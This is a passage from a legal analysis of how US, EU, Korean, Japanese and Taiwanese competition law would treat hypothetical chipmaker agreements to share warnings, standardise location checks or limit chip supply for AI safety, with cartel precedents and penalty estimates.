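Under Posner's opinion, the Justice Department can still prosecute or seek an injunction if price-fixing of a component has the required effect on American prices. The difference between these actions and private suits matters to foreign governments. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had raised concerns in the case about a wide reading of American law, but none had objected to the Department's own prosecutions over LCD panels, according to an article that Posner quotes. He thought private plaintiffs had less reason than the Department to show restraint.

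It is unclear whether HBM sold to Nvidia but delivered to TSMC counts as import trade. The buyer is American, but the memory first enters the United States inside an accelerator, if at all, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left the outer limits of import trade open. Under Agreement C, the firms would refuse some sales altogether, so a court would probably turn to the effects test. The firms could hardly call the effect on an American developer unforeseeable, because the agreement's purpose would be to stop that developer from getting chips.

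### The European tests

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU's internal market. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepts either of two grounds for applying it to foreign firms. Under the implementation test, which dates from the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1988, EU law applies if the firms carry out their agreement in the EU, for example by selling to customers there on the agreed terms. The firms do not need to have an office in Europe.

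The Court confirmed the other ground, the qualified effects test, in *Intel v Commission* (2017). Under this test, EU law applies when it is foreseeable that the conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Part of the case concerned Intel's payments to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel notebooks that used processors from Intel's rival AMD. Intel pointed out that the arrangements covered processors for delivery in China. The Court held that probable effects were enough, and that the Commission could consider Intel's strategy as a whole rather than judging each deal's effect in Europe separately.

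Under that reasoning, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would find it hard to contest jurisdiction over Agreement C. They might say that they had withheld chips from only one small European developer. The Commission could answer that the firms had adopted a single policy for all developers, covering most of the world's supply of advanced chips and HBM.

*InnoLux v Commission* (2015) concerned the size of a fine, not whether EU law applied. InnoLux, a Taiwanese member of the LCD cartel, had put some of its panels into finished products at its own factories outside Europe, and the group then sold those products to customers in Europe. The Court allowed the Commission to count these sales, but only the part of the price that corresponded to the panel. If the group sold a €200 monitor containing a €60 panel, the Commission could count €60.

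The *InnoLux* rule covers products made within the cartel member's own group. It would apply easily to Samsung, which puts its own memory into products it sells in Europe. SK Hynix sells HBM to Nvidia, an unrelated company, so the rule would not by itself add the value of that HBM to the fine calculation when Nvidia sells an accelerator in Germany. EU law might still apply through the qualified effects test. The Commission's fining guidelines also let it depart from the usual method, for instance by using each firm's share of worldwide sales when a cartel extends beyond Europe.

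ASML needs none of this analysis at home, because EU and Dutch law apply to what it agrees even if it signs abroad.

### South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

Article 3 of South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act expressly applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. Read literally, that would include very small effects, but in 2014 the Korean Supreme Court held, in cases about fuel surcharges on air cargo, that the effect must be direct, significant and reasonably foreseeable. Courts consider the content and purpose of the conduct, the type of goods and how firms trade them, and how much the conduct affects the Korean market. An agreement that the parties meant to cover the Korean market will normally meet this test.

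Samsung and SK Hynix would seldom have a credible argument on this point, because they would make most of their decisions in Korea and carry them out there. The clause matters more for TSMC, ASML and Tokyo Electron. A Korean AI developer that lost its accelerators under Agreement C could complain about all three if they had taken part.

Japan's Antimonopoly Act has no clause defining its reach abroad, but the Supreme Court set a test in December 2017. Manufacturers of picture tubes, the glass tubes in older televisions, had agreed minimum prices for tubes sold to the Southeast Asian factories of Japanese television companies, or to contractors there. They made the agreement and delivered the tubes outside Japan, where most of the televisions were also sold. The Court still upheld a fine on Samsung SDI's Malaysian subsidiary. It held that the Act applies to a cartel formed abroad if the cartel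 harms competition in a market that includes Japan, for example by restricting competition to supply buyers located in Japan. The judges treated the television companies as the buyers because those companies had chosen the suppliers and settled prices and quantities from Japan.

Motorola had made almost the same argument in Chicago, saying that it had decided in the United States what its subsidiaries would buy and at what price. Posner rejected this as an attempt to get around the company's own corporate structure. The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because Motorola wanted damages for itself and the Japanese case was about a fine. But under the Japanese ruling, headquarters control over purchasing can bring a sale within Japanese law even when the goods never enter Japan. If a Japanese cloud company negotiated from Tokyo for accelerators in a Malaysian data centre, Agreement C could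 well fall under the Antimonopoly Act.

Taiwan's Fair Trade Act has no special article on conduct abroad. A "concerted action" under the Act must be an agreement between competitors that would affect the functioning of the market. In December 2015 the Taiwan Fair Trade Commission applied this definition to makers of capacitors, small components that store electric charge. It fined ten companies, most of them part of Japanese groups, about NT$5.8 billion in total. The companies had exchanged information about prices and capacity at meetings and by email, largely outside Taiwan. The Commission relied on the effect in Taiwan, whose electronics industry buys capacitors in very large numbers.

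SK Hynix, Samsung and Tokyo Electron all send products to TSMC's factories, so an agreement between them could also have a strong effect in Taiwan. The capacitor case is a warning for Agreement A in particular, because it concerned sensitive information the firms shared with each other as well as the prices they charged.

Some important AI developers are Chinese, and Chinese law also has an effects test, under which the Anti-Monopoly Law applies to conduct abroad that eliminates or restricts competition in the Chinese market. A narrower Agreement C, aimed only at developers that the Chinese government controls, would match the American bill most closely but would also be the version most likely to provoke a Chinese case.

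### Who paid for the display cartel

Authorities in the places where the panels were sold imposed the large fines. Taiwan, where the manufacturers had met, imposed none of them. The amounts below are those that courts or authorities first announced, and two were later reduced on appeal.

| Maker | United States | European Union (2010) | South Korea (2011) | China (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU Optronics (Taiwan) | $500 million | €116.8 million | 28.5 billion won | 21.9 million yuan |
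| LG Display (Korea) | $400 million | €215 million | 65.5 billion won | 118 million yuan |
| Chi Mei, later InnoLux (Taiwan) | $220 million | €300 million | 1.6 billion won | 94.4 million yuan |
| Samsung (Korea) | None | None | 97.3 billion won | 101 million yuan |
| Chunghwa Picture Tubes (Taiwan) | $65 million | €9.0 million | 0.3 billion won | 16.2 million yuan |
| HannStar (Taiwan) | $30 million | €8.1 million | 0.9 billion won | 0.2 million yuan |

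The United States also fined three Japanese makers, Sharp, Hitachi Displays and Epson Imaging Devices, a total of $177 million, bringing the American fines to about $1.39 billion. The EU courts later cut InnoLux's fine to €288 million and LG Display's to €210 million. The Korean figures are headline amounts, and discounts for cooperation may have reduced the final fines.

Samsung paid no fine in the United States or the EU because it reported the cartel first. Under a leniency programme, the first participant to come forward with enough evidence can avoid the fine altogether.

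A US federal court can fine a participant in a conspiracy up to twice the gain from the offence. AU Optronics, which went to trial instead of settling, argued that only its own gain should count. The Ninth Circuit held that the gain of the whole conspiracy counts. The jury had put this at $500 million or more, so the fine could have been $1 billion. The trial court imposed $500 million, and the appeals court refused to subtract what the other participants had already paid. Two AU Optronics executives also received three-year prison sentences.

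### Memory chips, then and now

Memory makers fixed DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and both American and European authorities fined Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) for taking part. SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026) lists American fines of $300 million for Samsung, $185 million for Hynix, $160 million for the German firm Infineon and $84 million for the Japanese firm Elpida. Several executives went to prison. Micron escaped prosecution by reporting under the leniency programme. In 2010 the European Commission fined the participants €331 million in total, including about €146 million for Samsung and about €51 million for Hynix.

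China opened its own investigation in 2018. Origo's *Árkartellezőkre csaptak le a kínai hatóságok* (2018), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, describes officials visiting the offices of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron after DRAM prices doubled in two years. China does not appear to have announced any result.

The main 2026 case about memory chips is a private suit in California. Seventeen consumers and small businesses claim that the same three firms have conspired since late 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. According to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the firms together receive more than 91% of global DRAM revenue and that prices rose by 697% over 18 months. They want an injunction and triple damages. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case. She found the allegations plausible enough to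 proceed but did not decide whether they are true.

The plaintiffs had no direct evidence of an agreement. Competitors in a market with few sellers often make similar moves because they watch each other. That alone is lawful, so plaintiffs must also present facts that suggest an agreement. The firms quoted Posner's remark that such competitors "watch each other like hawks". Wise answered that the allegations were more like "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026).

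She found that a shift of capacity to HBM did not suggest collusion by itself, because HBM was more profitable. She also gave no weight to meetings at trade conferences or statements to investors. But she did give weight to the firms' delays in building factories, to the decisions by all three to abandon an older type of memory within the same quarter, and to their long-term contracts for HBM at a time when they were reportedly refusing similar contracts for ordinary memory.

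The most important fact for an AI safety agreement is that all three firms allegedly adopted nearly identical questions for vetting customers in January 2026. Wise found that this strongly supported an inference of conspiracy, even though the plaintiffs did not allege that the firms exchanged vetting information. Agreement A would probably require this kind of common questionnaire, so that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could look for the same signs of hidden AI training.

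This does not make common vetting illegal, but Samsung and SK Hynix could not expect a court to see a coincidence if they quietly adopted similar safety questions. They would do better to have the independent monitor write the questions and publish the safety reasons for each one. If customers were also asked how much memory they had in stock, or what they were paying elsewhere, the vetting would look much more like the conduct in the lawsuit.

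The suit would also make it risky for the three firms to discuss Agreement C. Legal 500's *Semiconductor Antitrust* (2026) advises chip firms to take special care when discussing industry-wide capacity cuts, shifts of capacity towards AI chips or HBM, and rivals' future production. Any negotiation of a joint supply limit would raise at least some of these subjects. The firms' answers to the complaint were due on 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027. Once the firms have to hand over documents, the plaintiffs could see any safety meeting notes that mention supply.

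### The penalty rules

Jurisdictions differ most importantly in whether they base penalties on the firm's whole turnover, only the sales that the agreement affected, or the money that the participants gained.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine on a company | Criminal penalties for individuals | Private damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if higher | 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Three times the loss, plus legal costs |
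| European Union | 10% of the group's worldwide turnover in the previous year | None under EU law, though some member states have them | The full loss with interest, with no multiple |
| South Korea | 20% of affected sales, plus a criminal fine of up to 200 million won | 3 years in prison or a 200 million won fine | Up to three times the loss |
| Japan | Normally 10% of affected sales over up to 10 years, plus a criminal fine of up to ¥500 million | 5 years in prison or a ¥5 million fine | The loss, with no multiple |
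| Taiwan | NT$50 million, or 10% of the previous year's sales in serious cases | 3 years in prison and a NT$100 million fine, after defying an order to stop | Up to three times the loss if the conduct was deliberate |

The Korean government announced in December 2025 that it planned to raise its maximum fine from 20% to 30% of affected sales. The change may take effect before a case ends, so a firm should calculate its risk at both rates. Japan fines repeat offenders and ringleaders at a higher rate.

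Jurisdictions also differ on who can bring private claims. In the EU, indirect purchasers can claim for any overcharge passed on to them, and the law presumes that a cartel causes harm. US federal law generally bars indirect purchasers from claiming damages, but several states allow it, so the consumers in the DRAM suit rely on the laws of California, New York and three other states as well as on federal law.

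### What SK Hynix could owe

SK Hynix is the simplest firm to calculate for because it makes almost nothing but memory. It reported revenue of 97.1 trillion won for 2025, about $68 billion at that year's average exchange rate, and an operating profit of 47.2 trillion won. Suppose it joined Agreement C for two years with no clearance anywhere and no American exemption, and every authority treated the agreement as a serious cartel.

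The limits in the EU and Taiwan come directly from the accounts. The others depend on the affected sales and the gain, so the example assumes affected sales of 10 trillion won in Korea and 4 trillion won in Japan over the two years. It also assumes that higher prices under the agreement cost buyers with valid American claims $3 billion, and that the participants gained $3 billion in total.

| Penalty | Calculation | Maximum |
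|---|---|---|
| EU fine | 10% of 97.1 trillion won | 9.7 trillion won |
| Taiwanese fine | 10% of 97.1 trillion won | 9.7 trillion won |
| Korean fine | 20% of 10 trillion won | 2.0 trillion won |
| Japanese fine | 10% of 4 trillion won | 0.4 trillion won |
| US fine | Twice $3 billion | 8.5 trillion won |
| US private damages | Three times $3 billion | 12.8 trillion won |
| **Total** | | **About 43 trillion won ($30 billion)** |

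That is roughly 91% of the company's operating profit for 2025, not counting any private damages outside the United States. At the planned Korean rate of 30%, the Korean fine would be 3 trillion won and the total about 44 trillion.

SK Hynix would almost certainly pay much less than 10% of its turnover, which is the EU's ceiling on fines. The Commission starts from up to 30% of one year's affected sales in Europe, multiplies this by the number of years the infringement lasted, and adds a single charge of 15–25% of a year's sales. If SK Hynix had €1 billion of affected European sales a year, a two-year infringement would give a starting figure of at most €850 million, or about 1.4 trillion won. No authority fined a member of the display cartel more than $500 million.

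American damages are the hardest part to predict. Each participant in a cartel can be liable for the whole loss, including the overcharge on its rivals' sales, and a firm that loses at trial cannot make the others contribute. Settlements by the others would reduce what it owes. But the $3 billion assumption covers only higher prices. An AI developer that lost its chips might also claim for lost business, and nobody has a reliable way to value a model it never trained.

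The 2025 accounts probably understate the ceilings on fines too. Legal 500 reports that global chip sales in July 2026 were 135% higher than a year earlier, and a European case decided in 2029 would use turnover from 2028. The EU ceiling counts Samsung's revenue from phones, televisions and everything else it sells. Samsung reported 2025 revenue of about 334 trillion won, so its EU ceiling would be about 33 trillion won, more than three times that of SK Hynix, even though Samsung has a smaller share of HBM.

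Penalties of this size would also make it harder for the participants to trust each other. The first firm to report a cartel can usually avoid the fine, as Samsung did with displays and Micron with memory. If Samsung and SK Hynix entered Agreement C without being sure it was lawful, each would have a reason to report it to the authorities before the other did.

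## Clearing an agreement under EU law

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption. Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission and national authorities enforce EU competition law, ended that system, and companies now judge their own agreements. An agreement that meets the treaty's conditions is lawful without approval. If it does not meet them, it is void, so the parties cannot enforce it against each other, and they risk the EU fines described above.

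The steps are the same for ASML and any foreign chipmaker whose agreement falls within the EU's reach. A lawyer first asks whether the agreement restricts competition. If it does so only through its effects, a public-interest aim may take it outside the ban. If the ban still applies, the firms have to prove that the agreement meets the four conditions of Article 101(3), the treaty's exception.

### Whether the agreement restricts competition

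Good motives do little to keep an agreement from being a restriction by object. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Ireland's ten main beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter, with those that stayed in business compensating those that left. Consultants had found overcapacity and recommended a cut. The Court still held that the plan restricted competition by object, because an agreement can have that object while also pursuing legitimate aims.

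Agreement C, the joint supply limit, would probably get the same treatment, because a cap on output closely resembles the Irish plan. If TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix set no cap but agreed not to supply developers that reject outside testing, that would be a collective boycott, which authorities usually put in the same category.

Technical cooperation can also be a restriction by object. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total over their discussions with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that neutralizes nitrogen oxides, and had assured each other that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. They had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation raised no concern, including a common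 filler neck for the tank and shared quality standards for the liquid. For Agreement B, the common verification standard, this suggests that chipmakers may agree on how a location check communicates but should never agree to limit its performance to what the specification requires.

The closest precedent for Agreement A, the warning exchange, is a 2006 Court of Justice judgment on a Spanish register of borrowers' credit histories. The Court held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition by object, and is unlikely to do so by effect if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify each other through the register, and all lenders have access on equal terms. Chipmakers could meet the last two conditions by having the monitor remove the reporting firm's name and by admitting Micron and smaller foundries. They cannot meet the first, because only three major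 firms sell HBM. An authority would therefore look closely at what each alert revealed. A customer's name alone could reveal to SK Hynix that the company was shopping for memory, so the monitor should alert only firms that already deal with the customer or have asked about it.

### Public-interest aims and the Superleague limit

The Court of Justice sometimes finds that a rule with restrictive effects falls outside Article 101 because it serves a legitimate public aim. The idea comes from *Wouters* (2002), which concerned a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule limited the services clients could buy, but the Court accepted that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their duty of confidentiality.

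*Meca-Medina* (2006) extended this reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers, banned after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, argued that the anti-doping rules unlawfully restricted their business. The Court upheld the rules after examining whether the restrictions were inherent in fair competition between athletes and went no further than necessary.

Like an anti-doping rule, a joint rule against supplying untested AI developers would exclude those who fail or refuse a test, and would claim to protect others. But the sports bodies made rules for participants in their own competitions, whereas the chipmakers would be making rules for their customers.

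*European Superleague* (2023) probably prevents Agreement C from relying on the public-interest reasoning in *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*. The company behind a proposed football competition challenged the rules that FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, used to decide whether to allow rival competitions. The Court held that the public-interest reasoning does not apply to conduct that restricts competition by object, so firms in that position must rely on Article 101(3). A month later the Court applied the same limit to minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers, which their professional body had presented as a guarantee of quality.

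The parties to Agreements A and B can still rely on *Wouters* if a court finds that the agreements restrict competition only by effect. In *Superleague*, the Court of Justice criticized FIFA and UEFA for lacking transparent, objective and precise criteria for their decisions. A safety body that flagged customers or certified chips would need published criteria of that kind, and affected companies should be able to appeal to someone outside the industry.

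### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition, even by object, is lawful if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit.
4. It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

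The authority has to prove that the agreement restricts competition, and the firms then have to prove its benefits. "Consumers" includes every direct or indirect user of the product, so Nvidia, a cloud company and a French AI developer all count.

The Commission has counted benefits to society in favor of an agreement before. In a decision published in 2000, it exempted an agreement by manufacturers of more than 90% of Europe's washing machines to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society from lower pollution were over seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines, and concluded that consumers would receive a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers saved nothing.

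The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors, take a narrower view of such collective benefits. The people who benefit must substantially overlap with the people who pay, and the benefit must be large enough to compensate those who pay. For example, the guidelines count cleaner air as a benefit to drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, because they breathe that air too. Protection from an AI catastrophe should easily pass the overlap test, since a catastrophe would harm the people who buy or use AI services along with everyone else.

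The benefit required depends on how much of it counts. Let C be the yearly cost to consumers, L the loss from a catastrophe and s the share of L that falls on consumers in the affected market. The agreement must reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe by at least C ÷ (L × s). Suppose European customers spend €20 billion a year on accelerators and the agreement raises prices by 5%, which costs them €1 billion a year. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost people in the EU €5 trillion.

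| Assumption | Reduction in yearly risk needed |
|---|---|
| The whole loss counts | 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 40% of the loss counts | 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 40% counts, and half of the benefit disappears because developers move to other chipmakers | 0.10 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000 |

These figures are invented, and they leave out innovation lost by excluded developers. Small changes in probability can justify large costs, but nobody can measure changes of this size reliably. A lawyer could make almost any agreement pass by assuming a bigger catastrophe, so the Commission would probably ask for evidence for each step in the argument before it looked at the total.

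EU law allows firms to rely on benefits that have not happened yet. In a 2009 case about GlaxoSmithKline's medicine prices in Spain, the Court of Justice asked whether it was more likely than not that the agreement would bring appreciable objective advantages. The chipmakers could fail this test if they described the advantage as preventing a catastrophe, because the catastrophe might never have happened anyway. They should describe it as a lower risk of catastrophe, which is a benefit in itself, just as a fire door benefits the people in a building even if there is never a fire. The firms would still have to prove that their agreement reduced the risk.

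For Agreement A, the parties could run a pilot and record how many diverted orders the monitor found that no single firm had noticed. The guidelines give particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognized academic bodies. According to Newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, said at a summit in Dublin that global competition is so fierce that firms do not seem to spend enough time and resources testing their models. Her statement gives some support to the idea that competition can weaken safety, but it does not show that controls on chips would help, and she was calling on the companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

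El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026), a Mexican opinion column, expects "safety-washing" in AI, much as some companies announced climate goals that nobody could verify. An authority would be right to suspect an agreement that raised chip prices immediately but offered no way to check its safety results.

A Dutch case shows how an agreement can fail on the third row of the table. In 2013 energy companies planned to close five coal plants under a national energy accord. The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, estimated that the closures would cost electricity customers about €75 million a year and produce cleaner air worth about €30 million a year. It did not count lower carbon emissions as a benefit, because the EU's emissions trading system let other companies use the spare allowances. If developers cut off by TSMC could order from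 SMIC in China, an authority could discount the benefit of Agreement C for the same reason.

An agreement fails the indispensability condition if something less restrictive would work. Under the guidelines, firms generally cannot claim that they need an agreement to achieve what the law already requires. According to Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report incidents, but it leaves an important gap because internal research models and testing before release are generally outside its scope. An agreement aimed at hidden training might therefore achieve something the Act does not require. The Commission could answer that the EU should close the gap by legislation, and that customers' individual contracts with chipmakers would restrict competition less than a joint refusal.

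An agreement that fails the fourth condition cannot be cleared, however large its benefits. The guidelines allow an agreement to cover a whole industry if the firms still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price or quality. Agreement B could meet that test, because TSMC and Samsung would still compete for every order. Agreement C with an output cap almost certainly could not. Shin-Shin Hua, in a co-written essay on EU competition law and AI, observes that market power over computing hardware is easier to measure than power over data or talent. The Commission would therefore have little difficulty showing that the chipmakers have market power. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic already worry about the huge cost of entering advanced chip manufacturing.

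### What reassurance the Commission can offer

The Horizontal Guidelines are free to use and cover much of what the firms would want to do. They suggest that firms exchange necessary but sensitive data through a clean team, a small group kept apart from commercial decisions, or through an independent trustee. Agreement A's monitor could be that trustee, but it would need its own lawyers because it could itself be held liable. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organized meetings and handled data for chemicals cartels, although it sold none of the chemicals itself.

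Under the guidelines, an agreement on technical standards will normally not restrict competition if any competitor can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with the standard, and everyone can obtain access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A separate chapter on sustainability gives more room for standards that bind their members. Participants must remain free to set themselves higher standards, and outsiders must remain free not to join. The group must also either avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality, or keep its combined market share to 20% or less. Chipmakers would have to rely on the first alternative. If an identity check added €30 to the price of a €30,000 accelerator, the increase would be 0.1%. The chapter's definition of sustainability is open-ended and mentions human rights and resilient infrastructure, but not AI safety.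 The firms could argue that AI safety fits the definition, but they should ask the Commission before relying on that argument.

The research block exemption, which runs until 2035, gives joint research firmer protection because it is a regulation, which courts have to respect. It clears a whole category of agreements, but it covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less. Samsung and TSMC together are far above that in foundry services, so they could not rely on it for a project to improve those services. ASML and Tokyo Electron barely compete and could use it more easily, for example to develop tools that record where a wafer has been. The exemption does not cover a decision by the whole industry to adopt the resulting technology. Joint research outside the exemption can still be lawful, especially if no firm could do the work alone.

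Firms with a new question can ask the Commission for a guidance letter, which gives its view of a particular plan. The Commission widened access to these letters in 2022 and issued two in July 2025. One concerned port terminal operators that wanted to cooperate in buying electric container-handling equipment. The other concerned carmakers that wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to patents used in technical standards. Both projects reduced independent decision-making in a defined area and relied on safeguards against sharing unnecessary information.

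A guidance letter from the Commission, like other guidance, gives less protection than an exemption, and the Commission can refuse to issue a letter. But it normally will not fine firms for actions they took relying on the letter in good faith. Agreement A is a good candidate for a letter because no European decision clearly covers a warning system for hidden AI training. The firms would have to describe the actual system in detail, since the Commission does not give letters on hypothetical questions.

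The Commission can also act quickly in an emergency. In April 2020, when hospitals were running short of medicines for Covid-19 patients, it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of mostly generic drug makers. The manufacturers could coordinate production and share the information they needed to do so. Any manufacturer could join, and the participants had to keep records of their meetings. The letter would be a weak precedent for the chipmakers in Agreement C, because it helped firms increase supply during a temporary shortage, while Agreement C would reduce supply, perhaps indefinitely. The parties to Agreement A could adopt the same record-keeping and open membership.

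Under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. It can do this only if the EU's public interest requires it. National courts and authorities could not contradict the decision. The Commission has never used this power, and firms can suggest that it do so but have no right to an answer. The Commission cannot use Article 10 to waive the law for a good cause, so the firms would still need the evidence that a court would demand.

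If the Commission has opened a case, the firms can offer binding commitments to change the agreement, as airlines have done to keep their alliances. If the Commission accepts them, it closes the case without deciding whether the original agreement was lawful. It does not normally accept commitments in cartel cases, which makes this a poor plan for Agreement C.

In 2025 the Commission consulted on revising Regulation 1/2003, and it aimed to propose a new text in 2026. It mainly wanted faster procedures and better investigative powers, including for digital evidence. A revision could make Article 10 more useful by letting firms apply for a decision and setting a deadline. It could not loosen the four conditions, which are in the treaty. The current rules remain in force unless the Council, where the member states' governments vote, adopts a replacement.

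### Why a Dutch statute would not protect ASML

The Dutch parliament could exempt AI safety agreements from the Dutch Competition Act, but ASML would gain little. EU law takes precedence over national law, and Regulation 1/2003 requires the Dutch competition authority (ACM) to apply Article 101 as well whenever an agreement may affect trade between member states, as almost any industry-wide chip agreement would. The ACM could give ASML informal guidance or decide that it had no grounds to act, but neither would stop the Commission from opening a case.

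In a 2003 case, Italian law had created a consortium of match manufacturers and provided for production quotas among them. The Court of Justice held that the Italian competition authority had to disregard national law that conflicted with Article 101. If the law had left the firms no choice, the authority could not punish them for what they did before its decision to disregard the law became final. If the law had only encouraged the conduct, the authority could punish them, though perhaps with a smaller fine. ASML could therefore still be punished if a Dutch law only permitted Agreement C.

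The Dutch government might point to Article 346 of the treaty, which lets member states protect essential security interests connected with arms production and trade. Measures under that article must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. ASML's machines make chips for phones and cars as well as for AI, so the article is a poor fit.

The government can, however, act directly. It already requires ASML to obtain licences to export certain advanced machines. When ASML obeys a licence refusal, it is complying with a public decision and needs no agreement with Tokyo Electron or anyone else. But the government must make the decision itself. If it asked the chipmakers to decide jointly who was safe enough to supply and then approved their list, Article 101 would still be a problem.

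A 1971 Council regulation allows the Commission to issue block exemptions for agreements on technical standards, research and specialization. The Commission could therefore adopt a block exemption for chip safety standards without new powers, provided the agreements it covered could be expected to meet the four conditions. It would need new powers from the Council for a block exemption covering supply limits, or warning exchanges that fell outside those categories.

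EU law exempts some sustainability agreements involving farmers from Article 101, on conditions that are easier to meet than the usual four. Legislators could do this because Article 42 of the treaty lets them decide how far competition rules apply to agriculture, but the treaty has no equivalent provision for chips.

The legally safest way to restrict supply would be for the EU to impose the restriction itself. If a regulation required a location check in every advanced accelerator sold in Europe, each firm would have to include one, and Article 101 would not apply to its doing so. Article 101 could still apply to anything the regulation left the firms to settle together.

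### The Commission's position on AI safety coordination

Several parts of the Commission responded to Amodei's call in September 2026. Its technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said companies have to prove their services are safe, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, a Cypriot report. He supported innovation that complies with the AI Act and said he knew of no approach from Anthropic about its proposal.

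Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more supportive. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, she said the EU would bring the major labs together to discuss how public authorities can support their efforts to "pace the frontier". She gave no date and named no companies, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

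The next day, Perlman (2026) reported that Europe's top antitrust enforcer, Commissioner Teresa Ribera, had raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Her department would handle any request for a guidance letter, but her concerns do not mean she would let the companies coordinate. A US official speaking the same day said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

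These statements are compatible, since the Commission can welcome a slower pace and still insist that public authorities supervise it. But none of them gives a chipmaker legal protection, and von der Leyen's invitation was to AI labs. ASML or TSMC could ask to attend the talks, but neither should treat an official's presence there as clearance.

Huijts thinks coordination on the pace of development could breach Article 101 if it restricts innovation or puts new entrants at a disadvantage. Carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible, in his view, if they do not hold back entry or expansion. El Financiero's column likewise accepts shared warnings, testing methods and compatible protection systems under certain safeguards, but lists coordinated caps on computing capacity among the difficult cases. Agreement C would impose such caps from outside.

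### The result for Agreements A, B and C

Agreement A can probably comply with Article 101 if the monitor shares no commercial data, uses published criteria and lets the customer respond, and if each firm decides separately whether to supply. If an authority found a restrictive effect anyway, the firms could argue under Article 101(3) that better detection benefits users as a whole. The Spanish credit case supports this argument too, because the Court looked at the effect on consumers generally and accepted that some borrowers might be refused credit or pay more. The firms should still ask for a guidance letter, mainly because the HBM market is so concentrated.

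Agreement B is the easiest to clear in its basic form, an open specification that nobody has to use and that meets the guidelines' conditions for standards. A promise to make no accelerators without the location check would be much harder to clear. The firms could cite the washing-machine decision, in which manufacturers also withdrew products from sale, but those manufacturers could measure the electricity that households would save. The chipmakers would have to estimate how far a location check lowered the risk of a catastrophe. A firm that wanted a compulsory check would do better to lobby for an EU regulation.

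The broad version of Agreement C, which excludes every developer without outside testing, would very probably infringe Article 101. It looks like a restriction by object, which would rule out the *Wouters* reasoning, and the firms would struggle to meet the last two conditions of Article 101(3) even if they could prove a benefit. A temporary refusal aimed at one developer during a documented emergency would have a better chance. The Commission could probably deal with such an emergency through a comfort letter, but a government order requiring the refusal would be safer.

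Although ASML makes no chips, the AC-Treuhand judgment would let the Commission fine it as a participant in Agreement C if it knowingly helped the chipmakers apply the limit, for instance by refusing to sell machines to a foundry that broke the agreement.

If ASML, acting alone, refused a customer, the relevant rule would be Article 102, which bans abuse of a dominant position. The Commission's new Article 102 guidelines, adopted on 3 September 2026, treat a market share below 40% as a soft sign that a firm is not dominant, according to Mondaq's *EU Article 102 Guidelines What Businesses Need To Know Now*. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so it could not rely on that threshold. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) adds that refusals remain a priority for the Commission, and that restricting access to an input developed for others can be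 abusive even if the input is not strictly indispensable. ASML could defend a refusal by showing an objective justification, such as specific evidence that the customer was diverting chips to a hidden AI project, and it would be wise to record that evidence before refusing the order.

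## Clearing an agreement in Taiwan

Taiwan still has the kind of prior-approval system that the EU gave up in 2004. Competitors that want to make a restrictive agreement must first apply to the Taiwan Fair Trade Commission and wait for its approval. TSMC therefore cannot sign first and argue the benefits later, as firms can under the EU's Article 101(3). An approval protects better than a European guidance letter, because an approved agreement does not break the ban on joint conduct and customers cannot claim damages under that ban.

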